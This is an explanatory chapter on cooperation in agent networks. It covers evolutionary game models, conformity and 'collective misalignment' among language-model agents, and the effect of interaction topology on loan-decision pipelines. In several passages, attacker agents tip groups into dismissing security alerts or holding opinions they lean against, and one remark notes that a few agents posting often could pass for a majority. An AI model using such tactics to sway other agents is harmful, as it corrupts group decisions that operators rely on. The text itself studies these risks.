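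Mistakes weaken cooperation among model-written strategies too. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, asked four models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, then ran the strategies as programs in 1,000-round matches with the usual payoffs. Populations of 12 agents, four of each type, evolved until one type took over. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the strategies from a direct prompt, the aggressive type took over in 2% of 500 runs. This rose to 24% when 10% of moves went wrong. That is still below the 33% expected by chance, so errors removed much of cooperation's advantage but did not reverse it.

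It is doubtful that these results predict much about agents doing real business. Cecilia Tilli argues in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* that the prisoner's dilemma was probably in models' training data, that their choices shift with the wording, and that they may detect that they are being tested. She proposes measuring separate properties, including how easily other agents can exploit a given agent. Playing a model against Press and Dyson's factor-3 strategy would be a simple test of exploitability. Over a long match, a model that always cooperated would average about 1.91 points a round, while one that always defected would hold both sides to about 1.

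## Cooperators and defectors on a changing network

Tit-for-tat and extortion both require an agent that remembers what its partner did. The effect of the network's edges is easier to see with simpler agents that always cooperate or always defect. If all of these agents meet each other equally often, defectors earn more, and if agents copy whoever earns more, the population ends up defecting. Cooperators can survive when each agent deals with only a few neighbours, because their neighbours can be other cooperators.

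### Clusters on a fixed grid

Martin Nowak and Robert May studied this in 1992 with agents on a square grid. *Spatial Games* (Nowak, 2006) works through the model. Each square holds one agent, which is connected by edges to its eight neighbours and plays each of them every round. Two cooperators get 1 each, a defector gets an amount T above 1 from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are zero or nearly zero. Every agent then copies the highest scorer among itself and its neighbours.

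A lone cooperator scores 0 and disappears at once, but a square block of nine can grow. If T is 1.65, the cooperator in the middle scores 8, the four on the sides score 5 and the four at the corners score 3. The highest-scoring defector outside the block touches three cooperators and scores 4.95. The side cooperator next to it scores 5, so the defector switches to cooperating and the block expands.

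Defectors can expand too. A lone defector among cooperators scores 13.2 and converts all eight neighbours. Each corner defector in the resulting block touches five cooperators and scores 8.25, which is more than a cooperator's maximum of 8. Cooperators therefore advance along straight edges and defectors advance at corners. This balance exists only when T is between 1.6 and 1.667. Most starting positions then lead to about 30% cooperators, in clusters that keep forming and breaking up. Below that range only blocks of cooperators keep growing, and above it only blocks of defectors do. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, a block of nine cooperators among defectors would neither grow nor shrink.

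### The benefit-to-cost rule

In *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006) looked for a general condition under which cooperation evolves. In their model, a cooperator pays a cost c for each of its k neighbours, and each neighbour receives a benefit b. At each step a random agent leaves and a copy of one of its neighbours takes its place. Neighbours with higher payoffs are more likely to be copied. A firm would follow roughly this rule if it replaced its purchasing agent with a copy of a trading partner's agent, usually a profitable one.

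Ohtsuki and colleagues found that selection favours cooperation when

b/c > k

Selection "favours" cooperation here if one cooperator among N − 1 defectors takes over the population with a probability above 1/N, the chance it would have if payoffs made no difference. In a population of 100, that threshold is 1%, so selection can favour cooperation even when most lone cooperators die out.

The rule comes from comparing a cooperator and a defector that border the same vacancy. Each has k − 1 other neighbours. Copies settle next to their originals, so on average the cooperator has one more cooperator among those neighbours than the defector has, which gives it an extra b. But it also loses c for each of its k neighbours, so its advantage over the defector is b − kc. If b = 5 and c = 1, the advantage is 5 − 4 = 1 with four neighbours and 5 − 8 = −3 with eight. Selection therefore favours cooperation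 with four neighbours and opposes it with eight, although the agents and the payoffs are the same.

The derivation assumes fixed edges, the same number of neighbours for every agent, a population much larger than k, and a game that has only a small effect on who gets copied (*weak selection*). Simulations with 100 and 500 agents fit the rule well even on irregular networks, with k as the average number of neighbours, though the condition appears to be necessary but not quite sufficient. The result depends much more on how agents replace one another, as the table shows for a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1.

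| How strategies spread | Condition for cooperation | Four neighbours | Eight neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours compete to fill a random vacancy | b/c > k | Favoured | Opposed |
| A random agent keeps its strategy or imitates a neighbour | b/c > k + 2 | Opposed | Opposed |
| A successful agent replaces a random neighbour | None | Opposed | Opposed |

In the last row, only the payoffs of agents at the boundary between cooperators and defectors matter, and the defector always has the advantage there.

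Some of a real agent's connections also matter more than others. For one class of such networks, Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, replace k with an "effective degree", a measure of how many neighbours an agent has that takes into account how much each connection matters. An agent that occasionally messages 50 others but trades mostly with three may then count as having few neighbours.

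People on fixed networks have mostly not behaved as these models predict. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, placed groups of 24 people on five differently shaped networks and found that shape had no significant effect on average contributions. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, analysed 400 people who played either on a square grid or with neighbours that changed every round. Experiments of this kind have found much less cooperation than the models predict. The review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* suggests several reasons, including that the benefits in experiments may be too small compared with the costs, and that people respond to how many neighbours cooperate rather than to which neighbours earn most. The rule is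 therefore a better guide to populations in which somebody copies the successful agents, as a company choosing software might, than to populations in which agents react to their neighbours.

### How prosperity leads to collapse

So far the edges have been fixed. In *Prosperity is associated with instability in dynamical networks* (Cavaliere, Sedwards and colleagues, 2011), they change as agents come and go. At each step a newcomer picks an existing agent as its role model, and is more likely to pick one with a higher payoff. The newcomer copies the role model's strategy, links to the role model with probability p, and links to each of the role model's neighbours with probability q. A random agent then leaves, along with all its edges. Agents cannot drop a partner or change strategy while in the network.

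A typical run has 100 agents, a benefit three times the cost, p = 0.6 and q = 0.85. One newcomer in 10,000 adopts the opposite of its role model's strategy. The population alternates between nearly all cooperators and nearly all defectors without any outside cause.

Suppose the cost is 1 and the benefit is 3, and start with cooperators. Each edge between two of them earns both agents 2, so the best-connected agents earn the most and newcomers tend to copy them. A role model with 10 neighbours gives a newcomer 0.6 + 0.85 × 10 = 9.1 edges on average. As long as newcomers arrive with more edges than the average agent, the network becomes denser. This is a reinforcing loop because more edges raise the payoffs of well-connected agents, who then attract more newcomers.

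A defector can also gain more in a denser network. In this run, each extra point of payoff raises an agent's chance of being a role model by 1%. With five cooperating neighbours, a defector earns 15 points where a cooperator would earn 10, so newcomers are 5% more likely to copy the defector. With 30 cooperating neighbours, it earns 90 where a cooperator would earn 60, and newcomers are 35% more likely to copy it. Newcomers that copy a defector inherit many of its edges to cooperators. Each time a defector replaces a cooperator, every neighbour loses 3 points, so nearby cooperators become less attractive as role models while the defectors become more attractive.

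The network breaks up only after the defectors have taken over. While some cooperators remain, well-connected agents still earn more and newcomers still copy them. Once everybody defects, all payoffs are zero, and newcomers pick role models without regard to their connections. When agents have four neighbours on average, a newcomer then gets an average of 0.6 + 0.85 × 4 = 4 edges, about as many as a departing agent takes away. So the density falls until agents have about four edges each, and the network splits into pieces. This is collective misalignment in the sense of an outcome worse than any member wants, since even the defectors, who gained while there were cooperators to exploit, end up with payoffs of zero.

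Recovery starts with a newcomer that happens to cooperate. At first it earns no more than anyone else, and less than any defector it benefits. If another newcomer copies it by chance and the two link up, each earns 2 from the other. Recovery is slow while neighboring defectors earn more than the pair. But if the cluster survives, the numbers of cooperators and edges grow together until the network is dense again.

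How often the network switches between the two states depends mainly on q. At q = 0.6, cooperators form separate groups, which makes it hard for a defector's strategy to spread. Switches are about a hundred times rarer than at q = 0.75, but the agents have few edges and get low payoffs. The network's long-run total payoff is highest close to the q at which switches are most frequent. When q is close to 1, nearly everyone links to everyone and defectors dominate.

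Cavaliere and colleagues also derive a condition for cooperators to be the more common type in the long run. For weak selection, a large population and rare changes of strategy, it is

b/c > (3 + 3v + v²)/(2v + v²), where v = N(1 − q)

With 100 agents, the ratio has to exceed 1.07 at q = 0.85, 2.33 at q = 0.99 and 3.8 at q = 0.995. These thresholds do not depend on the probability p. Because the condition applies to the long-run average, a network can satisfy it by a wide margin and still collapse from time to time.

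A similar cycle occurs in some bacterial colonies. Cooperating cells of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* build a film that holds them together, mutants that don't produce the adhesive spread through it, and the film falls apart. Cavaliere and colleagues also draw a more tentative parallel with financial crises, which came after banks had become much more closely connected.

An earlier model, in Angus (2006), *Cooperation Networks*, suggests that the cycle does not require newcomers to copy connections. Its agents play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, and two agents that both signal approval form an edge, which makes them more likely to meet again. When matches can last long enough, neither cooperative nor defecting networks persist. In this model too, an edge disappears only when one of the two agents it connects leaves the population.

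### One defector, and the signs before a collapse

Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting the Collapse of Cooperation in Evolving Networks*, measured how dangerous a single defector is. They let a network of 100 cooperators develop for 1,000 steps, added one defector, and ran the simulation until one type had disappeared. Newcomers always copied their role model's strategy, so no defector could arise independently of the first. They repeated this 20,000 times for each value of q, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.02.

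Cooperation almost always survived over a wide range of q, but past a threshold its chance of surviving fell abruptly. When selection was stronger, meaning that payoffs mattered more to who gets copied, the collapse happened at lower values of q but was more gradual. Under stronger selection, a single defector also became almost certain to win at high q.

The reverse experiment, which added one cooperator to a network of defectors, succeeded less reliably. The chance of success rose as q fell but never reached 1, and the network recovered dependably only when several cooperators were added at once. The earlier model could recover quickly because new cooperators kept appearing, so most could fail before one succeeded. An operator who wants to restore cooperation among AI agents would probably do better to introduce a connected group of cooperators than to replace agents one at a time.

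A system close to a tipping point often recovers slowly from small disturbances. The booksellers' loop shows why. When the product of the multipliers is 0.898, a disturbance halves in six or seven rounds, but at 0.99 it takes 69. Cavaliere and colleagues found the same slowing in their networks, along with three other changes as q approached the threshold:

- The network took longer to get rid of a defector.
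- Defectors became more numerous before they died out.
- Agents had more edges on average.
- Edges between two cooperators became scarcer relative to edges between a cooperator and a defector.

These trends are clear in medians over thousands of runs, but they are much less useful as a warning of collapse. Under weak selection, all four signs predicted collapse poorly until the threshold was near. The average number of edges followed q most consistently, but it was often a misleading guide to risk because networks also become denser while cooperation is still safe. The ratio of cooperative to exploitative edges was generally the most accurate sign under weak selection, and all four signs did better under strong selection. An operator would need to know which agents are defecting to use the ratio. Measuring recovery time would require deliberately introducing a defector, which is reasonable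 in a test network but risky in a live one.

### Leaving a defector

The agents in these models can't leave their partners. If they could, they would have a better response to defection than retaliation. Cutting an edge to a defector affects only that defector, whereas retaliation in many network experiments also hurts cooperating neighbours, because a player has to make the same choice towards all its neighbours.

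In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) found that cooperation stayed high when people could change their connections frequently. People tended to break links with defectors and form new ones with cooperators, which gave everyone a reason to cooperate. An experiment summarised by MindBlog (2018) found very high cooperation on changing networks even when people knew nothing about others' reputations. It also found that cooperation was just as high on fixed networks under some conditions, so being able to change connections isn't always necessary.

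Choosing partners seems to matter more than movement alone. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015) let people move around a grid with empty squares and found no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds because the people at the edges stopped tolerating neighbouring defectors.

*Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks* (2013) reports experiments with 1,529 people in 90 networks, in which cooperation was highest when connections changed at an intermediate speed. When they changed too slowly, people kept many connections, even to defectors.

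A small calculation shows why slow rewiring is a weak threat. Suppose that cooperating costs 5 cents per neighbour and gives each neighbour 10 cents. An agent with a cooperative neighbour gets a net 5 cents a round from that edge if it cooperates and 10 cents if it defects. If δ is again the chance of another round, and the neighbour cuts the edge to a defector with probability r, the expected totals are

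5/(1 − δ) for cooperating, and 10/(1 − δ(1 − r)) for defecting

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when r ≥ (1 − δ)/δ. At δ = 0.9, the neighbour has to leave a defector with a probability of at least 11% a round. Even this rate is not enough if the defector can easily find a new partner, a problem that reputation systems address.

*Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* describes a game with these payoffs that lasted 30 rounds, though the players did not know how many there would be. Each round, 5% of pairs came up for rewiring, and one person in each pair decided. A given neighbour could therefore leave in only one round in 40 on average. If the threat of leaving were all that mattered, a player who defected against a cooperating neighbour would earn about $2.13 from that connection over the game, compared with $1.50 for cooperating.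 In the experiment, autonomous software agents were able to increase cooperation by rearranging people's connections. The operator of a platform for AI agents could likewise change who deals with whom without changing the agents themselves.

Partner choice does not always sustain cooperation. *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation* notes that cooperation still declines over time on changing networks, though it does better than on fixed ones. In *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, selfish behaviour spread between neighbours even when people had a lot of control over their connections, while cooperative behaviour spread only on relatively fixed networks. *Know Thy Neighbor* reports that cooperation on changing networks can suffer when people have to pay for information about their partners.

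These results are compatible with the cycle of collapse, because the experiments let people cut edges to defectors and the models did not. For cooperation to survive in a network with both processes, cooperators would probably need to cut those edges faster than newcomers copied the defectors and their connections.

*Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from language models. Eight agents played 16 rounds with the same payoffs of 5 and 10 cents. Between rounds, agents could drop a neighbour or add a new one after seeing its previous move. The agents ran on Mistral, Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Phi-3, which are small and now old models. Groups made up entirely of the cooperative Mistral or Llama 3 tended to gain edges, while groups of the less cooperative Gemma 3 lost them. In mixed groups, Mistral cooperated in 94% to 100% of its moves,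 depending on the starting network, and Phi-3 in 28% to 37%.

The researchers credit the random starting network with raising cooperation. In the mixed groups, overall cooperation was 76% on the random network, compared with 70% and 66% on the other two. But the random network also started with the fewest edges (2.5 per agent, compared with 3.5 and 6.25), so the cause may have been its low density rather than its randomness. The researchers didn't run a comparison without rewiring, so the experiment doesn't show that partner choice caused the cooperation. The instructions had a larger effect. Cooperation was 65% under neutral instructions, 89% when the agents were told to maximise their own wealth, and 93% when they were told to maximise society's.

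### Does a hierarchy belong to the network?

Edges also determine whom agents pay attention to. In October 2026, Olivier Auber reported in *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* that a hierarchy had formed among AI agents that began as equals. Auber concluded that the hierarchy was "a property of the network, not of the nodes", and that aligning agents one by one therefore can't be enough.

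Nine to 25 agents, all running the same language model, drew on a shared canvas for about an hour. Each controlled a square of 20 by 20 pixels and could see the whole canvas. Nobody told them what to draw. With no other constraints, they made elaborate, separate drawings. Auber then gave each agent a word limit for describing the shared picture and told it to imitate a neighbour if it couldn't stay within the limit. The drawings converged, and the agents imitated some agents more than others. In a third version, they tried to make the picture surprising yet easy to describe, and together produced scenes such as a cat drinking milk.

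The clearest hierarchy appeared in the fourth version, in which each agent also had to predict how the canvas would develop. A separate copy of the model scored the predictions, and every agent saw the resulting ranking. When deciding whom to follow, agents could then prefer the best predictors, nearby agents and striking shapes. A few agents took the lead, and others reproduced what they drew. Auber describes a reinforcing loop in which accurate agents attract imitators, the canvas comes to look like the leaders' work, and the leaders can then predict it more easily. Their lead lasted until a new pattern appeared elsewhere on the canvas and other agents took over. The leaders were not exploiting their followers, because leaders gained attention but no payoff and followers lost nothing.

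Auber's claim is plausible in principle, because a copying rule can produce inequality among identical agents, and chance determines which of them benefits. Suppose two agents start with one follower each, and each new follower picks an agent with a probability equal to that agent's current share of the followers. Over a long run, there is a 50% chance that one agent ends up with more than three quarters of the followers. If the new followers chose by tossing a coin, the agents would almost certainly end up with close to equal shares.

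The experiment gives weaker support, because the fourth version had a copying rule of this kind built in. It displayed a ranking and let agents favour those at the top. The ranking also used each agent's average score since the start, so an early lead would fade slowly even if the agent's later predictions were ordinary. Auber acknowledges that the ranking may have amplified the hierarchy, but says that some agents already attracted more imitation in the second version, which had no ranking. However, that version also told agents to imitate, and some agents would be imitated more than others by chance.

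It is also doubtful that the agents started as equals. Auber did not control for their position on the canvas, their place in the prompt sequence or the wording of their prompts. In a three-by-three block, for example, the middle agent has eight neighbours and a corner agent has three. If position explains which agents led, the hierarchy did come from the network, but the network was not symmetric. If prompt wording explains it, the hierarchy came at least partly from the agents.

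The sessions were too few and too short to show whether the same agents kept returning to the lead. Repeating them with the ranking hidden would show how much of the hierarchy depends on the ranking being visible. Moving the agents, with their prompts, to different squares between sessions would help distinguish the other explanations. If whichever agent occupies a particular square leads, position is responsible. If the same agent leads from different squares, Auber's claim is wrong for that agent. If both the leading agent and its square change each time, the claim is well supported.

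## Language models that follow the majority

Auber's agents were told to imitate their neighbours, but language models also tend to follow one another without being told to. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly they do this in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. They conclude that a group of individually aligned agents can settle and remain on a position its members lean against.

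### Fifty agents and a list of opinions

A typical group in the study had 50 agents, all running the same model. Each agent supported one of two opinions, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". At each step, the researchers picked an agent at random, showed it a list of the other 49 agents' opinions, and asked it to choose which opinion to support. The prompt offered no reward for agreeing. Agents had no memory of earlier steps and didn't see their own previous answer. They also got new random names each time, so none could build a reputation.

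Every agent in this network is connected to every other, and the model's response to the list determines whether an agent switches sides. Conformity is a reinforcing feedback because each agent that switches adds its name to the other side of the list, which makes the next agent more likely to switch too.

De Marzo and colleagues tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, mostly political disputes and a few matters of taste, such as cats versus dogs. They describe a group's state by m, the share of agents supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second. The value of m is 1 or −1 when all agents agree and 0 when they are evenly split.

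One of the pairs was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". From an even split, groups running Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, always moved to self-identification. When 35 of the 50 agents started on biological sex classification (m = −0.4), some runs ended with nearly all agents on one opinion and some with nearly all on the other. When 45 started there (m = −0.8), almost every run ended on biological sex classification. But groups running the same model always ended up favoring renewable energy, however few agents supported it at the start, and on the gender pair, the starting majority never determined where groups running the smaller Llama 3.1 8B ended up.

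### How strong a leaning has to be

One formula fitted almost all the models and opinion pairs. The probability that an agent picks the first opinion is

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures the pull of the majority, and h measures the model's own leaning, which is positive if it favours the first opinion. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent picks its preferred opinion 60% of the time when the others are evenly split. It becomes indifferent when 55% of them disagree with it.

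If an answer counts as 1 for the first opinion and −1 for the second, an agent's average answer is 2P(m) − 1, or tanh[β(m + h)]. The group stays where it is when this average equals its current state:

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

Suppose only five of 50 agents hold the opinion they all lean towards. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, the next agent picks that opinion with probability 5.7%. This is less than the 10% of agents who already hold it, so its support shrinks. With h = 0.3, the probability is 11.9%, so its support grows.

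At h = 0.1 the equation has three solutions. Two are stable, at m = 0.97 and m = −0.93. The third, at m = −0.20, is the tipping point between them, so the group gets stuck at m = −0.93 if more than about 60% of its agents start on the side they lean against. At h = 0.3 the only solution is near m = 0.99, and the group reaches it from any start.

The critical leaning lies where the tipping point and the unwanted stable state merge. There the curve tanh[β(m + h)] just touches the straight line m, so both have a slope of 1. At any solution the curve's slope is β(1 − m²). Setting this equal to 1 gives m = −√(1 − 1/β), and putting that back into the equation gives

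h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, this is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. If β is 1 or less, the curve is never steeper than the line and no group can get stuck.

| Pull of the majority (β) | Critical leaning (h_c) | How often an agent with that leaning picks its preferred opinion when the others are evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% |
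| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |
| 4 | 0.54 | 99% |

The last column shows that a test under neutral conditions can reveal little about how a group will behave. At β = 3, agents can pick their preferred opinion 93% of the time when the group is evenly split, yet the group is on the edge of getting stuck on the other opinion.

These solutions strictly apply only to very large groups. In a small group, a run of unlikely answers eventually carries the group past the tipping point. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, the formula implies that this takes an average of about 500 answers per agent in a group of 20 and roughly 50,000 in a group of 50. A "stuck" group therefore stays stuck for a very long time, but not forever, which physicists call *metastable*.

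### How many opinion pairs are at risk

De Marzo and colleagues fitted β and h for each model and opinion pair, then calculated the share of pairs whose leaning was below the critical value. The share was over 60% for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini.

They then tested the prediction on 20 random opinion pairs per model, with ten simulations per pair. Each simulation started with 95% of the agents holding the opinion the model leaned against. The critical leaning separated the pairs where the group stayed stuck on that opinion from those where it recovered. This is good evidence for the formula, because the researchers had fitted it only to single answers and it still predicted how whole groups behaved.

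The percentages are less reliable. The S-shaped curve appeared with all five prompt wordings the researchers tried, but changing the wording could move a pair across the critical line. The percentages also depend on which opinions are on the list, and this list includes several versions of the disputes over guns and abortion.

### A memory that no agent has

De Marzo and colleagues also added agents that never changed their opinion, then removed them. On the gender pair, 35 of these fixed agents made a group of 50 switch to the side it had been biased against, and the group stayed there after they were removed. On renewable energy, the group returned to its original opinion once the fixed agents were gone, even though there had been 225 of them.

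The formula shows why removing agents need not undo the effect of adding them. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, it takes 15 fixed agents to tip a group of 50 away from its preferred opinion. When they leave, the group stays at m = −0.93. Bringing it back takes only six fixed agents on the other side, because the group's own leaning now helps. With no fixed agents, the group can be in either state depending on what happened earlier, a dependence on history called *hysteresis*.

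The agents themselves remember nothing, so the group's memory is held in the list of their latest answers. Each agent reads the others' answers there, and a list with 48 names on one side produces more answers on that side. If an operator restarts one agent or swaps it for a fresh copy, that agent or its replacement reads almost the same list and probably gives the same answer. An auditor who questioned an agent outside the group would find nothing wrong, because the model has not changed. To erase the memory, the operator would have to change many opinions at once or hide the list.

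Hiding the list some of the time may be enough to remove the unwanted stable state. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, that state disappears if agents answer without the list a fifth of the time, assuming they then answer as they would in an evenly split group. If they answer without the list more than half the time, the state disappears however slight their leaning towards the preferred opinion. Nobody has tested this on the groups in the study, but it would be easy to try.

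In another experiment, the researchers moved gradually from 30 fixed agents on one side to 30 on the other and back again. The group switched at different points on the way out and on the way back, close to where the formula predicted. In some cases, fixed agents making up less than 10% of the group were enough to make it switch. But the group had only 50 update steps to adjust to each change. If a step is one agent's answer, as it is elsewhere in the study, over a third of the agents would not yet have answered when measurement began. Part of the gap between the switching points may therefore come from delay rather than lasting memory, so the experiment in which the fixed agents left for good is better evidence of memory.

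An attacker may not need that many agents. The other agents respond to the opinions they see, so a few agents could pass for a large group by posting very often.

### What "aligned" means here

The study's title and abstract refer to misalignment, but the experiments involve no human values. A group counts as "aligned" if it holds the opinion its model leans towards and "misaligned" if it holds the other one, so a group whose model leans towards cats is misaligned if it settles on dogs. Collective misalignment here means only that the group reached an outcome its members would not have reached by themselves. If a model's own leaning is wrong, conformity might equally keep a group on the right answer.

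The researchers also estimated each leaning from answers that agents gave while they could see the list, and a model's preference when alone may be different. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied agents that met in random pairs and earned points for choosing the same word. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to agree on "gay", even without attackers or a lopsided start, so testing one agent would have predicted the wrong direction.

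Following the majority isn't necessarily a mistake either. If 49 others had examined a question independently, their view would deserve some weight. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, found that a number moved DeepSeek's and Claude's stated opinions about as much when it came from a peer as when it had no stated source, so the models may be weighing evidence more than giving in to social pressure. But the evidence in De Marzo and colleagues' groups is poor, because the 49 opinions come from copies of one model, and most of those copies had read the list before answering.

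Models seem to conform less when they can check the answer. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people heard several actors give the same wrong answer to an easy visual question before answering themselves. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports a text version in which two Llama models went along with the majority in fewer than 1% of trials. But Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) found in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* that frontier models do shift their answers towards an invented consensus. Still, conformity is probably a greater danger for matters of judgement than for plain facts.

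Unlike the agents in the study, real agents also have memories, deal with only some of the other agents, and usually have more than two options. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) tested the first two differences. Twelve agents met in pairs, remembered their last five meetings and decided whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert. Six were attackers that always chose to dismiss it. After the researchers replaced the attackers, the average dismissal rate returned close to its original level, whether the attack had lasted five rounds or 30.

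Magistrali and Shani's explanation uses the same condition as the derivation above. A slope below 1 allows only one stable state, and the steepest slope they estimated for the group's response was 0.904, although the margin of error included 1. The recovery does not establish that memory and pairwise meetings protect a group, because the choice of model may also explain it. They told the agents to match their partners and used Llama 3.1 8B, which also had a weak majority pull in De Marzo and colleagues' study.

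Magistrali and Shani offer a practical way to test a group. They used the group's behaviour before any attack to predict its average dismissal rate with two, four and five attackers, and their predictions were accurate to within one percentage point. Tests of a single agent were much less reliable. The dismissal rates for two alerts differed by about four percentage points when an agent judged them alone, but by 28 points in a group.

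### Will better models conform less?

De Marzo and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as models improve, because more capable models followed the majority more closely. Their evidence is thin. They compared larger and smaller versions within three model families, and the difference was pronounced only in Qwen 2.5. They also switched reasoning off, or set it to the minimum, in every model that offered it.

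A larger experiment suggests the opposite. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had agents running 13 models choose among 48 unfamiliar songs by title, read the lyrics of four, and recommend any they liked. Some agents could see how many recommendations each song already had. Seeing these counts changed every model's choices, but the change was two to three times as large for models without reasoning. When the songs were listed in order of popularity, models with higher scores on a general capability index changed their choices less (correlation −0.85).

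The two studies are compatible if larger models read the list more carefully and reasoning helps them discount it. Agents could also judge the songs themselves, whereas the opinion pairs came with no arguments. Even so, less conformity did not guarantee that choices would move back towards the songs' underlying appeal. They did so in 15 of 16 groups in an earlier experiment with people, but groups of language models showed no consistent movement in either direction.

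A developer also cannot predict a group's behaviour from how easily one agent sways another. In Yang's tests, DeepSeek moved the most in response to a single peer and Claude the least. But in written discussions among six agents, groups running Claude converged, while groups running DeepSeek stayed far apart.

### Does safety depend on who talks to whom?

If a group can reach an outcome its members would not reach alone, its structure may matter more than its members. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026) argues that interaction topology determines safety. Interaction topology is who sees whose output, in what order, and how the group combines the outputs into a decision. The paper also argues that aligning each model can't fix a bad structure, and that larger models make matters worse.

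Their evidence comes from a simulated loan office, where four agents running the same model played a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. They assessed 5,760 invented applications, one for every combination of six attributes, such as credit score and income. In one arrangement, the agents worked in sequence, each reading what the earlier ones had written, and the last one decided. The researchers changed only the order of the agents.

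| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% | 21.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% | 21.5 |

Approval rates were lowest when the risk manager went first and highest when the data scientist did. A difference of over 20 points is large for a choice of order that a designer might make without much thought. The effect requires no feedback loop, because later agents in a sequence never affect earlier ones.

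But the table contradicts the claim that larger models make things worse, at least for the effect of order, which was almost two-thirds smaller in the larger Llama model. Bajaj and colleagues have stronger evidence on agreement. In the large models, agents agreed more than 99.9% of the time and almost never corrected an earlier error, while the small model's agents agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors. Copies of a good model might agree without influencing one another, but the researchers also say that the roles' approval rates were much closer when each worked alone. If so, the later agents were mostly adopting the first one's view.

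In the second arrangement, the four agents worked separately and a fifth, the judge, combined their recommendations, so the order no longer mattered. With the 3B model, however, the judge approved 98% of applications, including 95% of those with low credit scores, which made its decisions nearly useless to a lender. With the 70B model, it approved 75% of applications with low scores and 90% of those with high scores. The topology was the same in both cases, and whether it worked depended on the model. De Marzo and colleagues also found a difference between models: on the same opinion pair in the same fully connected network, Gemma got stuck and Llama did not. The evidence supports testing models and topology together, but not the stronger claim that topology matters instead of the model.

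*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for the weaker claim. The researchers simulated up to 100,000 agents that earned points for choosing the same word as a neighbour. Each agent followed a response rule taken from one of four language models, all now old. On a network of 10,000 agents in which a few had many connections, they measured what share of agents had to be fixed to overturn an established word. The median was 35% when the fixed agents had the fewest connections, 16% when they were placed at random, and 3% when they had the most connections. The models were the same in each case, so the difference came entirely from the fixed agents' positions.

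Topology had much less influence on which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. One exception was GPT-4o choosing between "she" and "he". "She" won when any two agents could meet, and "he" usually won when each agent had four fixed neighbours.

The effect of memory can also depend on network topology. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, put 16 agents, each with three neighbours, on eight networks and had them try to agree on one of ten letters. A longer memory slowed groups down in networks with short paths between agents. In more clustered networks, it made groups settle faster, but into factions using different letters.

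De Marzo and colleagues' thresholds come from groups in which every agent sees every other, so all are equally connected. Where connections are uneven, an attacker who could choose well-connected positions might need far fewer agents. Large groups of agents already exist outside such experiments. Passaro and colleagues mention about 1,200 agents at OpenAI that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face. The operator of a group that large would need a record of which agents read which others' output before it could estimate how many compromised agents could tip the group.

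## Language-model agents sharing a limited resource

Agents can affect one another without exchanging messages or watching each other's moves. If several agents draw on the same computing budget, job queue or stock of fish, whatever one takes is unavailable to the rest. Such a resource is a *commons* if it regrows and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. In 1968 Garrett Hardin argued in *The Tragedy of the Commons* that users tend to ruin a commons because each gains by taking a little more. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later showed that communities can avoid this with rules they make themselves.

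Each agent affects all the others through the shared resource and can't target just one of them. If one agent takes too much, all the others lose, including those that held back. If another agent retaliates by taking more, it hurts everyone again.

### How a slightly greedy catch empties a lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built GovSim, an early and influential test of how language models handle a commons. In its fishing scenario, five agents share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents catch some, and the fish that remain then double in number, up to the limit. If S is the stock at the start of a month and H is the total catch, the next month's stock is

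min(100, 2(S − H))

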